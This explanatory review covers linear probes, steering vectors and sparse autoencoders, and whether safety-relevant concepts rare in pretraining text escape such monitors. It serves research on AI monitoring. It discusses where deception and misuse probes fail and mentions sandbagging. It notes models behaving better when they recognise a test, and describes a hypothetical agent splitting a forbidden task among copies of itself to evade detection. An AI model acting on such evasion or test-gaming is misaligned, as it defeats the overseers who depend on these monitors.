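# Probes and steering vectors for safety-relevant concepts that are rare in pretraining text

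## Probes, steering vectors and linear representations

A large language model takes a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next, producing many intermediate numbers along the way. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as deception, from these numbers. A steering vector changes the numbers while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken the concept in what the model writes. AI companies and safety researchers use both tools, usually assuming that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. Much of the support for this assumption comes from concepts that are very common in training text, such as sentiment, gender or the capitals of countries. It is much less clear whether the assumption holds for concepts that the training text seldom mentions, such as a niche piece of hazardous knowledge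 or an unusual form of deception.

### Activations, layers and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds entries from the previous layer's lists to produce a new list for every token. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the multipliers until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The list computed for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small, freely downloadable model, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 entries.

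An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where distances and angles follow the same formulas as in two or three dimensions. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), training arranges this space so that inputs with similar features end up close together, and a single activation can lie far along many directions at once. The activation for the Matterhorn, for example, can lie far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "tallness".

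To call a concept a direction is to claim that activations further along one direction in the model's activation space carry more of that concept, whatever else the text is about. The idea is older than today's models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that a network trained on text had learned word vectors in which the difference between "king" and "queen" nearly equalled the difference between "man" and "woman". How well such regularities held depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

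### A probe and a steering vector by hand

The plainest probe is linear. It computes

score = w · h + b

where h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot means: multiply the entries pairwise and add up the products. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe the standard version as a logistic regression at a single layer and token. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, and training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels on a set of example texts.

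Suppose a model's activations have two entries instead of thousands, and training a probe on four labelled sentences gives w = (2, 1) and b = −7.

| Sentence | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive A | (3, 2) | 6 + 2 − 7 = 1 |
| Deceptive B | (5, 2) | 10 + 2 − 7 = 5 |
| Honest A | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 − 7 = −5 |
| Honest B | (1, 2) | 2 + 2 − 7 = −3 |

Both deceptive sentences score above zero, and both honest ones score below. A new sentence with activation (2, 1) scores 4 + 1 − 7 = −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability of deception.

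The common recipe for a steering vector involves no fitting at all. It takes the mean activation over examples with the concept and subtracts the mean over examples without it:

v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

The deceptive sentences average (4, 2) and the honest ones (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). To steer, one replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength of the push. With α = 1, the new sentence moves from (2, 1) to (5, 2), the very point where Deceptive B lies, and the probe's probability jumps from 12% to 99%. With α = 0.5 it reaches (3.5, 1.5) and 82%. A negative coefficient pushes the other way: α = −1 takes Deceptive B back to (2, 1).

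The probe's weights w = (2, 1) and the steering vector v = (3, 1) point in similar but not identical directions, because training picks w to separate the groups, while v is the difference between their means. Adding αv to the activations raises the probe's score by 7α whatever the model then writes, so only running the model shows whether its output becomes more deceptive. Lee and colleagues distinguish "representation formation", whether a linear map can recover a concept from the activations, from "representation use", whether the model's later computation relies on that concept. A successful probe is evidence only of formation, but they find that the literature often conflates the two.

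The same vector can sometimes serve as both a probe and a steering vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores a response for a personality trait by averaging the model's layer-20 activations over the response and taking the dot product with a vector for the trait. Adding that vector to the activations steers the model toward the trait.

These recipes require knowing the concept in advance and collecting labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ typically sets weak or negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec f + b_dec (notation from *Mood Matters*, 2026). The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, which holds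 many more directions than the activation has entries. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of features in use, so only a handful of features respond to any one input. Researchers or other language models name a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, though some features have no clear meaning.

### AUROC and recall

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also sets off more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Recall at a fixed false positive rate describes a single threshold. For example, if the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless cases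 trigger the alarm, recall is the share of true cases that trigger it.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 2% of harmless responses score above every deceptive response, and the other 98% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless responses has to be above the score of every deceptive response, so recall is zero.

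Published results often pair an AUROC with a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) obtained AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for distinguishing honest from deceptive responses. When they set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged the performance insufficient as a robust defence. The choice of harmless cases matters because casual chat may be easier to distinguish from deception than an honest answer given under pressure. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that, across four monitoring targets, details such as calibration and what counts as one case changed the conclusion suggested by AUROC.

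### Monitoring, auditing and steering

Probes can monitor a model after release, while people use it, and Google DeepMind has used them this way to detect cyberattack requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas a second language model that checks every prompt could double that cost. The best probes matched prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

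Some of these probes were not linear, because a standard linear probe averages its score over every token in the prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long document can have little effect on the result. The team replaced the average with variants that select the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text. Training on varied data also helped. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence still got through about as often as before.

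Pre-release audits can use steering vectors as a measurement tool. A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested. To check for this, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its automated behavioural audits. According to the model's system card (the safety report published with a release), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. This suggests that the ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable. Another possible explanation in the card is that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, so suppressing this removes a safeguard that would be present in real use.

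Steering aims to change what a model does. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) identified directions for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A sycophancy vector points toward the trait, so a negative coefficient should reduce it, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that it does in the Gemma and Qwen model families. The coefficients were large, −2000 for Gemma and −200 for Qwen, on unit-length vectors. Because steering this strong might disturb a model in any direction, the study compared the results with those from ten random vectors at the same strength. Even when steering works on average, its effect on some inputs is negligible or the opposite of what was intended, as Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

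### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In the strong form of the hypothesis, this is true of every concept a network uses, and in the weak form it is true of some. A counterexample can refute the strong form, but Lee and colleagues complain that the weak form is nearly irrefutable, because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis doesn't cover the concept that failed. They also find that a large share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis cite it to justify linear tools without testing it.

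Their remedy is to limit the claim to a named model, layer, concept and dataset, and then ask whether any linear map from the activations predicts the concept within a stated margin of error. A small change in the definition of the concept can reverse the answer. When Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that instead labelled stones relative to the player whose turn it was, as "my stone" or "your stone", reached 99%.

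The best-known exception in language models comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. This takes two dimensions, because a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends. To test whether the circle affected the models' answers, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the complete activation from a prompt about the other day.

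This finding counts against only the one-direction version of the hypothesis. The circle lies in a plane, and a linear map with two outputs recovers it, which is consistent with the broader idea of a linear map. Rarity doesn't explain the circle either, since the names of the days are among the most common words in English.

Circular representations can complicate steering. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B at an even pace, starting from an early layer. The output changed slowly near each day and abruptly in between. Moving halfway toward the next day shifted the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction off the circle shifted it by one to two hours. They do not dispute that the circle exists, but their evidence suggests that it holds seven separate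 states and that the points between them represent nothing in particular. If other concepts behave this way, halving the strength of a steering vector would not necessarily halve its effect.

Much smaller networks of another type can depart from linearity more thoroughly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat strings of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks stored each token at a magnitude that depended on its position, forming layers like an onion's, so any straight direction cuts through several layers. In networks with 64 dimensions, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while edits that rescaled the token by position worked 87% of the time. The linear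 edits worked every time in networks with 1,024 dimensions. Having too few dimensions seems the most likely cause of the non-linear storage, but these networks did one artificial task, so the result is weak evidence of how a large language model would encode a safety concept.

Researchers do not yet know why a concept has a linear representation in one model, layer and dataset but not in another. One possible explanation is the concept's frequency in the pretraining text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) found that frequency correlates strongly with linearity for factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital.

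## The argument that rare concepts escape, and what "rare" means

If frequency matters for hazardous knowledge and unusual forms of deception as it seems to for capitals, probes and steering vectors may fail on some of the concepts that matter most. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Some safety-relevant concepts are rare in pretraining text.
2. Models represent rare concepts weakly, nonlinearly, or along directions entangled with those of other concepts.
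3. Probes and steering vectors work only where the representation is strong and linear.
4. A model can still use a rare concept well enough to cause harm.

The conclusion is that a model may be dangerous exactly where its monitors fail. This follows only if all four premises hold for the same concept in the same model. None of them always holds, and the third is too strong as stated, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes detect a concept that a linear probe misses.

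### Ability without a linear representation

A monitor's failure to detect rare concepts matters mainly when the model handles those concepts competently but doesn't represent them linearly. If a model represents a hazardous technique too weakly to explain it, its answer would be useless, and missing it would do little harm.

Merullo and colleagues found one such case in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With five examples in the prompt, the model named the constellation that a star belongs to 84% of the time. But when the researchers edited a star's representation through a fitted linear map, the answer changed as intended only 44% of the time (the causality score). A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text.

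Only two of the 24 relations in the study, this one and the one between a product and its company, had accuracy far above causality. In the finished model, the two measures were within 11% of each other on average. Ability and linearity usually went together, which counts against the argument, though both exceptions were low-frequency relations, as the argument predicts. Even the constellation result doesn't show that a monitor would fail, because the causality score requires one linear map that works for every star, while a probe that only has to recognise text about astronomy has a much easier task.

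A model may also get the missing knowledge from its prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons. The models lacked this knowledge but could still use it when the prompt supplied it, for example through a search tool. The hazardous text is then in the prompt, so a monitor that reads text instead of activations might catch it.

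### Five things called rarity

| What is rare | What one counts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Occurrences of the word or phrase | Pretraining text |
| A pairing | Training sequences or documents that contain both terms | Pretraining text |
| Coverage | Different documents, and different kinds of document | Pretraining text |
| Labels | Labelled examples for building a probe or steering vector | The researcher's dataset |
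| Cases | The share of monitored conversations that show the behaviour | Deployment |

A word can be fairly common while the pairing that matters is rare. The constellation name Boötes occurs 2,817 times in the Pile, a public training corpus. In Dolma, the several times larger corpus behind OLMo-7B, a star and its constellation share a training sequence only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues found that causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together (r = 0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared.

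A high count can also come from a small amount of text copied many times. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) found the blog boilerplate "You can follow any responses to this entry through" 784,000 times in the C4 corpus. About half of the documents in RedPajama, another corpus, are duplicates. A passage copied onto a thousand websites counts the same as a thousand independent discussions of its subject, but it seems less likely to teach a model the concept and more likely to teach it the wording.

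Whether a concept is rare also depends on how narrowly it is defined. Deception in general is common in novels and newspapers, but a particular strategy may hardly appear in text at all, such as an AI agent dividing a forbidden task among copies of itself so that each copy's share looks harmless. Whether a deception probe would catch that strategy depends on whether the model represents it as a case of deception or as something separate.

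A concept can be rare in pretraining text and still have plenty of labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues made a topic rare in pretraining text, but they had 24,453 documents on it and trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, some hazardous and some harmless. Labels can also be scarce for a concept that is common in text. Fiction contains plenty of feigned ignorance, but a researcher who wants a probe for a chatbot feigning ignorance may have to produce and label every example. How often a concept comes up in use can also differ from how often it appears in pretraining text. People have written at length about cyberattacks, the target of Google DeepMind's probes, but requests for help with one are presumably a tiny share of what users type. A product launched after pretraining is absent from the training text but may come up in thousands of conversations a day.

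A monitor can fail because there are few labeled examples or because the concept's base rate is low, even when the model represents the concept perfectly. A probe's failure is therefore not, by itself, evidence that rarity in pretraining weakened the representation.

### Counting words in trillions of tokens

Testing the first premise means searching corpora too large for anyone to read. Elazar and colleagues built two tools for this and applied them to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. One passes through a whole corpus and tallies features such as document lengths or repeated phrases. When there are too many possible values to hold in memory, as with all ten-word sequences, it stores a short code for each, so two sequences may occasionally get the same code. The other is a search index that returns the number of documents that mention a word, a phrase, or a combination of several.

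Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made exact counting fast for phrases of any length by using a suffix array. Take the text "the cat saw the dog". A suffix is the stretch from any word to the end, and in alphabetical order the five suffixes are:

- cat saw the dog
- dog
- saw the dog
- the cat saw the dog
- the dog

Both occurrences of "the" are now next to each other. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it and works out how many lie in that range. It finds them by repeatedly halving the list, so doubling the corpus adds only about one step. Infini-gram covers 5 trillion tokens, and a count over RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

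Neither tool counts exactly the text a model trains on. Models train on fixed-length sequences, which often split a document, so two terms in the same document may never appear in the same sequence. Merullo and colleagues wrote their own program to search the actual training sequences for about 10,000 terms, which took 900 processors about a day. Whole-document counts were slightly higher but very close, which suggests that this less compute-intensive method is good enough for factual relations.

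### What the counts miss

An exact count is a minimum, because a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place is enough to prevent a match, as Nik Khah (2026) notes in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*. A 140-word paragraph from a famous novel typically returns zero, even though the corpus contains many copies of the book. A zero can also mean that the index was offline, so Nik Khah began every batch of queries with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and discarded the batch if they returned nothing.

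Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a phrase is found. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports 838 occurrences of "olympics gold medalist" and 95,816 of "olympic gold medalist" in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The paper's search program finds such variants by comparing word vectors and allowing for extra or missing words. The researchers used it to look for test questions that had leaked into the corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the looser search flagged 36 more, of which the researchers confirmed 29 by reading them. This gain is modest, but it may be larger for concepts, because their wording varies more than that of test questions. The program compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". Searching by the overall meaning of a passage would avoid this, but *SoftMatcha*, the 2025 paper on the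 program's predecessor, describes that approach as coarse and mainly suited to finding documents on similar topics.

Many safety-relevant concepts have no standard phrase to search for. "Sandbagging" can mean deliberately doing badly on a test, but a count of the word would also include passages about stacking bags against a flood, and it would miss a story about a student who fails an exam on purpose if the story never uses the word. Merullo and colleagues restricted their study to factual relations partly because other associations are harder to count. For example, models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris".

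One alternative to counting words is to classify documents. Elazar and colleagues did both for toxic language. Across the corpora, a classifier labelled between 1% and 16.5% of documents toxic, while matching against a list of toxic terms flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. The lowest figures differ by a factor of a hundred, even though researchers have studied toxicity for years. Estimating how often an unusual deception strategy appears would require a classifier for that strategy, and the labelled examples needed to build one may not exist.

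Rarity also varies from corpus to corpus. Nik Khah counted 747 sentences from six novels in the Pile and in the corpus behind the OLMo-2 models, and the counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15. A typical sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo-2 corpus and ten times in the Pile. Verbatim sentences probably vary more than concepts do, because their counts depend heavily on how many copies of a book each corpus includes. Still, a low count in one public corpus is weak evidence about a model trained on another, and the leading companies keep their training corpora private. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, described these companies as "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

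Without the corpus, one can try to infer from a model what text it was trained on. A model should predict a sentence better if it was trained on that sentence. Nik Khah tested this by comparing sentences from the novels, mostly with near-copies that differed by one word. A small OLMo-2 model's predictions distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.60, and did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. Merullo and colleagues instead estimated a term's frequency from how linearly the model represented relations involving it. About 70% of their estimates for single terms fell within a factor of ten of the true count, but their estimate for Boötes in the Pile was 974,550. Their method couldn't test the argument because it assumes the link between frequency and linearity that the argument has to establish.

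### Filtering makes hazardous topics rarer

Developers deliberately remove some topics from pretraining data, which is better evidence that those topics are rare than any count. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from their hazardous-biology documents, then dropped every pretraining document that contained two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of all documents. The team preferred removing too much to removing too little. In a later training stage, adding a classifier to check the flagged documents reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%, so the word list alone had probably caught a lot of harmless biology. Filtering can therefore also make concepts close to a hazardous topic rarer.

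Companies also filter pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training experimental models (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). According to Fortune, OpenAI's model card for its 2025 open-weights model reports that the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents, so the number of documents that mention a topic could overstate how much the model learned from them.

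Outsiders often cannot tell what a developer removed from its pretraining data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention harm filtering. They also ran seven filters on web pages that named people. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the sentences, while a quality filter that kept pages resembling a reference collection removed 33–45%. A concept that people discuss mainly on informal web pages could therefore become rare without anyone deciding to remove it.

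Deliberate filtering most clearly supports the first premise, but it also undermines the fourth, because it is meant to leave the model unable to help. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline. A filtered topic fits the argument only if enough text gets past the filter or someone supplies the knowledge later. A capable model might also assemble a deception strategy that appears in no text, using familiar ideas about lying, tests and rewards. The ability is therefore plausible, but nobody can measure how rare the strategy is. Because those ideas are common, the model may also represent them strongly enough for an ordinary deception probe to detect them.

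## How often a fact must appear before it is represented linearly

The best evidence for the second premise, that models represent rare concepts less linearly than common ones, comes from facts about people, places and things. Merullo and colleagues counted how often pairs of names, such as a country and its capital, appeared together in the pretraining text of three open models. They also measured how well one linear map could replace the model's computation from the first name to the second. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the method for extracting such a map, called a linear relational embedding.

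### Replacing the model's computation with a linear map

The sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet) through a relation (playing an instrument). As a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers gather what it has learned about Davis into the activation at the last token of his name, and later layers use that activation to predict the next word. Let s be the activation for the name at a middle layer, and o the activation at the last layer, which the model converts directly into a prediction. Then o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt and F is all the layers in between.

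F is far from linear, but most curves look straight over a short enough stretch. A first-order expansion relies on this. Around the activation s₀ of one known subject,

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

where W = ∂F/∂s at s₀, and b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀.

W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s. Each entry of W is the rate at which one entry of o changes as one entry of s changes, so if o and s each have 4,096 entries, W has almost 17 million.

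The same calculation with single numbers shows the method's limits. If F(s) = s² and s₀ = 3, then W is the slope, 6, and b = 9 − 18 = −9. At s = 3.1 the approximation gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At s = 5 it gives 21, but the true value is 25. So the same W and b can work for every musician only if F is nearly linear across them.

Hernandez and colleagues compute W and b at eight subjects of the same relation and average the results. Each time, the prompt also contains the other seven subject–object pairs, so that the model gives the right kind of answer. The averaged map changes the output too little from one subject to another, so they multiply W by a constant β greater than 1:

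LRE(s) = βWs + b

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that β helps because, without it, the part of the output that all subjects share dominates, and the map gives much the same object for every subject. Merullo and colleagues changed the recipe by choosing β separately for each relation and by not requiring the model to answer the eight examples correctly. Dropping that requirement let them use the same eight examples throughout training, and examples that the model got wrong worked just as well.

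### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top prediction matches the model's own, whether or not that prediction is true. The causality score tests the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, take o′, the output for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens, and solve for the change in s that should produce it. With β = 1,

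Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Adding Δs to the activation for "Miles Davis" should change the answer to "guitar". In the single-number example, raising the output from 9 to 9.6 takes a change of 0.6/6 = 0.1. Δs is a kind of steering vector, derived from slopes instead of from the difference between two averages. The output barely changes along many directions of s, and an exact inverse would make Δs enormous along them. The researchers therefore use an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions that affect the output most. Hernandez and colleagues count an edit as a success if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. Merullo and colleagues report this strict criterion separately and use a more lenient one for their main score.

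They preferred causality to faithfulness because a model early in training may give the same word for every subject, and a map that always returns that word would then score high on faithfulness. Both scores use only the first token of the answer, so a success can be almost meaningless. When Rohweder and colleagues asked a model where 91 people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them.

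A good map can recover a fact even when the model's answer contradicts it. Hernandez and colleagues tested 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the fact. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, gave the true answer 2% of the time, while the map's top prediction was true 54% of the time. A monitor for dishonest answers would need similar access to the facts a model encodes, and this method provides it only for relations that have a good map.

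### The thresholds

Merullo and colleagues fitted maps for 24 factual relations in GPT-J and in two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they counted co-occurrences in the training sequences, which total about 2 trillion tokens. They also used eight checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, the earliest after 41 billion tokens. GPT-J's training sequences were not available, so they counted documents in the Pile instead.

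Co-occurrence and causality had a correlation of 0.82, so co-occurrence accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in causality (0.82² = 0.67). The subject's frequency alone accounted for 44% and the object's for 35%. Average causality was above 0.9, which the researchers consider nearly perfectly linear, once a relation's subjects and objects appeared together 1,097 times for GPT-J, 1,998 times for OLMo-7B and 4,447 times for OLMo-1B. The paper's abstract rounds these figures and swaps the first two, giving 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J.

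Each threshold is an average over all the facts in a relation, not the number of times a model must read one particular fact. A few famous pairs could raise a relation's average above the threshold. A relation below the threshold may also have a good map, but relations above it usually do.

### Counts or shares of the text

The same threshold held after 41 billion tokens of training and after 2 trillion, which suggests that the number of co-occurrences matters more than their share of the text. Two thousand co-occurrences is one per 20 million tokens at the earlier stage. At the later stage it is one per billion, or about one in 7,500 novels, which is roughly 50 times as sparse. At the lower figure of 1,000 co-occurrences, the later rate is one per 2 billion tokens.

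If the threshold is a number of co-occurrences, more concepts should reach it in a larger corpus. A pair that co-occurs 200 times in 2 trillion tokens would co-occur 2,000 times in 20 trillion tokens with the same mix of text. Merullo and colleagues did not train a model on more text, so this is an inference from their checkpoints. Larger models may also need fewer exposures, because OLMo-7B's threshold was less than half of OLMo-1B's, but the researchers caution that three models are too few to establish this.

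Some concepts would still be too rare in a larger corpus. Stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times, so the corpus would have to be roughly 95 times as large, or 190 trillion tokens, for them to reach OLMo-7B's threshold. Adding other text also doesn't raise the count for a hazardous topic that developers filter out, or for a deception strategy that no text describes.

### Stars, chief executives and food

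OLMo-7B scored 84% on accuracy but only 44% on causality for constellations, which is still the closest evidence that a model can use a rare concept well without representing it linearly. Hernandez and colleagues had already found a wider gap in GPT-J. The model correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. They suggested that some relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. That can't explain the constellation result, because there are only 88 constellations.

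The names of the stars may explain this. Rohweder and colleagues found that a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, associates the star "rho01 Cnc" with "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", terms related to computer-controlled machine tools. Cnc is also astronomers' abbreviation for the star's constellation, Cancer. With five worked examples in the prompt, a model could decode the abbreviation without knowing anything about the star. It would then score well on accuracy, but the star's activation would mainly represent machine tools and contain little information that a linear map could use. The more such names the dataset contains, the weaker it is as evidence that a model can handle a rare concept.

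The count of 21 may also be too low, because it leaves out text that spells a star's name differently. *LMEnt* (2025) offers a way to fix this. It provides a pretraining corpus that marks which entity each mention refers to, along with 12 models of up to a billion parameters trained on that corpus. In its first experiments, both co-occurrence and the form of the mention affected how models learned facts. The experiments did not test whether the models represented these facts linearly.

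For foods and their countries of origin, the linear representation formed before the model could reliably name the country. At one point in training, causality had reached 65% while accuracy with five examples was only 42%. Causality can exceed accuracy because it measures whether an edit produces the intended answer, which can happen even if the model can't name the right country for the unedited food. Further training closed the gap. This order would help with monitoring, since the linear representation would be in place before the model could use the concept reliably.

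### Estimating frequency when the data are closed

Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate word counts from the linear maps' scores, the language model's accuracy and the probability the language model gave to the correct answer. On relations left out of the forest's training data, the average error for single objects was a factor of about 8, compared with 67 without the maps' scores.

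The method also worked on a second model, once the researchers had adjusted for the amount of training text. When trained on OLMo-7B and tested on GPT-J, it predicted 65% of object counts to within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for a version without the maps' scores and 31% for guessing the average count. The advantage was much smaller when it was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B, where the three figures were 49%, 41% and 41%.

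Co-occurrence counts, which track linearity best, were harder to estimate. On OLMo-7B, 68% of the method's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, but guessing the average achieved 67% because most of the counts are close together. The method transferred especially poorly to stars and constellations, and its estimate for Boötes was almost 350 times too high. It could still be accurate for low counts, estimating 59 occurrences for Caroline Bright, Will Smith's mother, when the true count was 48.

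### A weaker link in a newer model

The closest study to a replication is by Rohweder and colleagues, who fitted maps for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with the object's frequency and 0.14 with the subject's. Co-occurrence was a weaker predictor than in the earlier study, and no longer the strongest. However, the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer study measured faithfulness instead of causality, counted whole documents instead of training sequences, and correlated ranks instead of values.

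With only 28 relations, the difference between 0.46 and 0.57 could easily be chance, and one scoring mistake can greatly change a result. Two relations with years as answers at first appeared perfectly faithful because the first token of every answer was a blank space. Without a correction, this mistake would have reduced the study's main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

The main correlation is between faithfulness and a measure that ignores the relation. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "France is known for" and used the slopes from those prompts to rank the words it was ready to produce about each subject. A relation's map tended to be more faithful when the model's answers for that relation ranked higher on this list. The researchers suggest that a map works when the model readily produces the answer from the subject alone.

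On this account, a rare subject could have a linear representation of the one thing it is known for. A toxin that people write about only because it is toxic might be an example. The counts provide some support for this. Of the documents that name a subject, the share that also name the object, pooled over each relation, had a correlation of 0.55 with faithfulness, slightly higher than the plain count had.

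The study also compared common and rare subjects within one relation. OLMo-3-7B correctly named the capitals of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, but the linear map reproduced only 12 of these answers. It reproduced seven of the nine for countries in the original dataset and five of the 13 for countries the researchers had added, which appear less often in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it gave Paris, and for Kazakhstan it gave the country's own name. This comparison tests the worry more directly than a comparison of different relations does, because the model knew all of these capitals. But if rarity made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

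More training text may not be enough to make a relation linear. The linear map from companies to their chief executives was 5% faithful in OLMo-3-7B, no better than in GPT-J, although OLMo-3-7B was trained on far more text. These pairs may still be too rare, or, as Hernandez and colleagues suggested, a linear map may work poorly when a relation has many possible answers.

### Number lines

Numbers allow a finer test than names because they have a fixed order and distances between them. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, counts how often each whole number from 0 to 10,000 appears in four pretraining corpora. Large numbers are generally rarer than small ones, and the paper describes the decline with a power law, count(N) ∝ N^α. If α is −1, for example, 1,000 appears a tenth as often as 100. The paper then reduces the activations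 for numbers in each of nine models trained on these corpora to positions along a single line.

The line was less compressed in models whose corpora mentioned large numbers relatively often. Models with less compressed lines were also better at judging which of two numbers is larger. Rare numbers seem to be represented in the right order but too close together to distinguish well, so their representation is weak more than nonlinear. The evidence is again correlational, and the nine models were trained on four corpora, which provide only four frequency distributions.

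Rarity doesn't appear to make the activations noisier. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured how much the activations for each of 26 numbers varied in three models, and found that frequent numbers varied more (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85). Less variation helps a probe, so it might partly make up for the closer spacing. But small numbers are usually more frequent, so it's hard to tell whether size or frequency is responsible.

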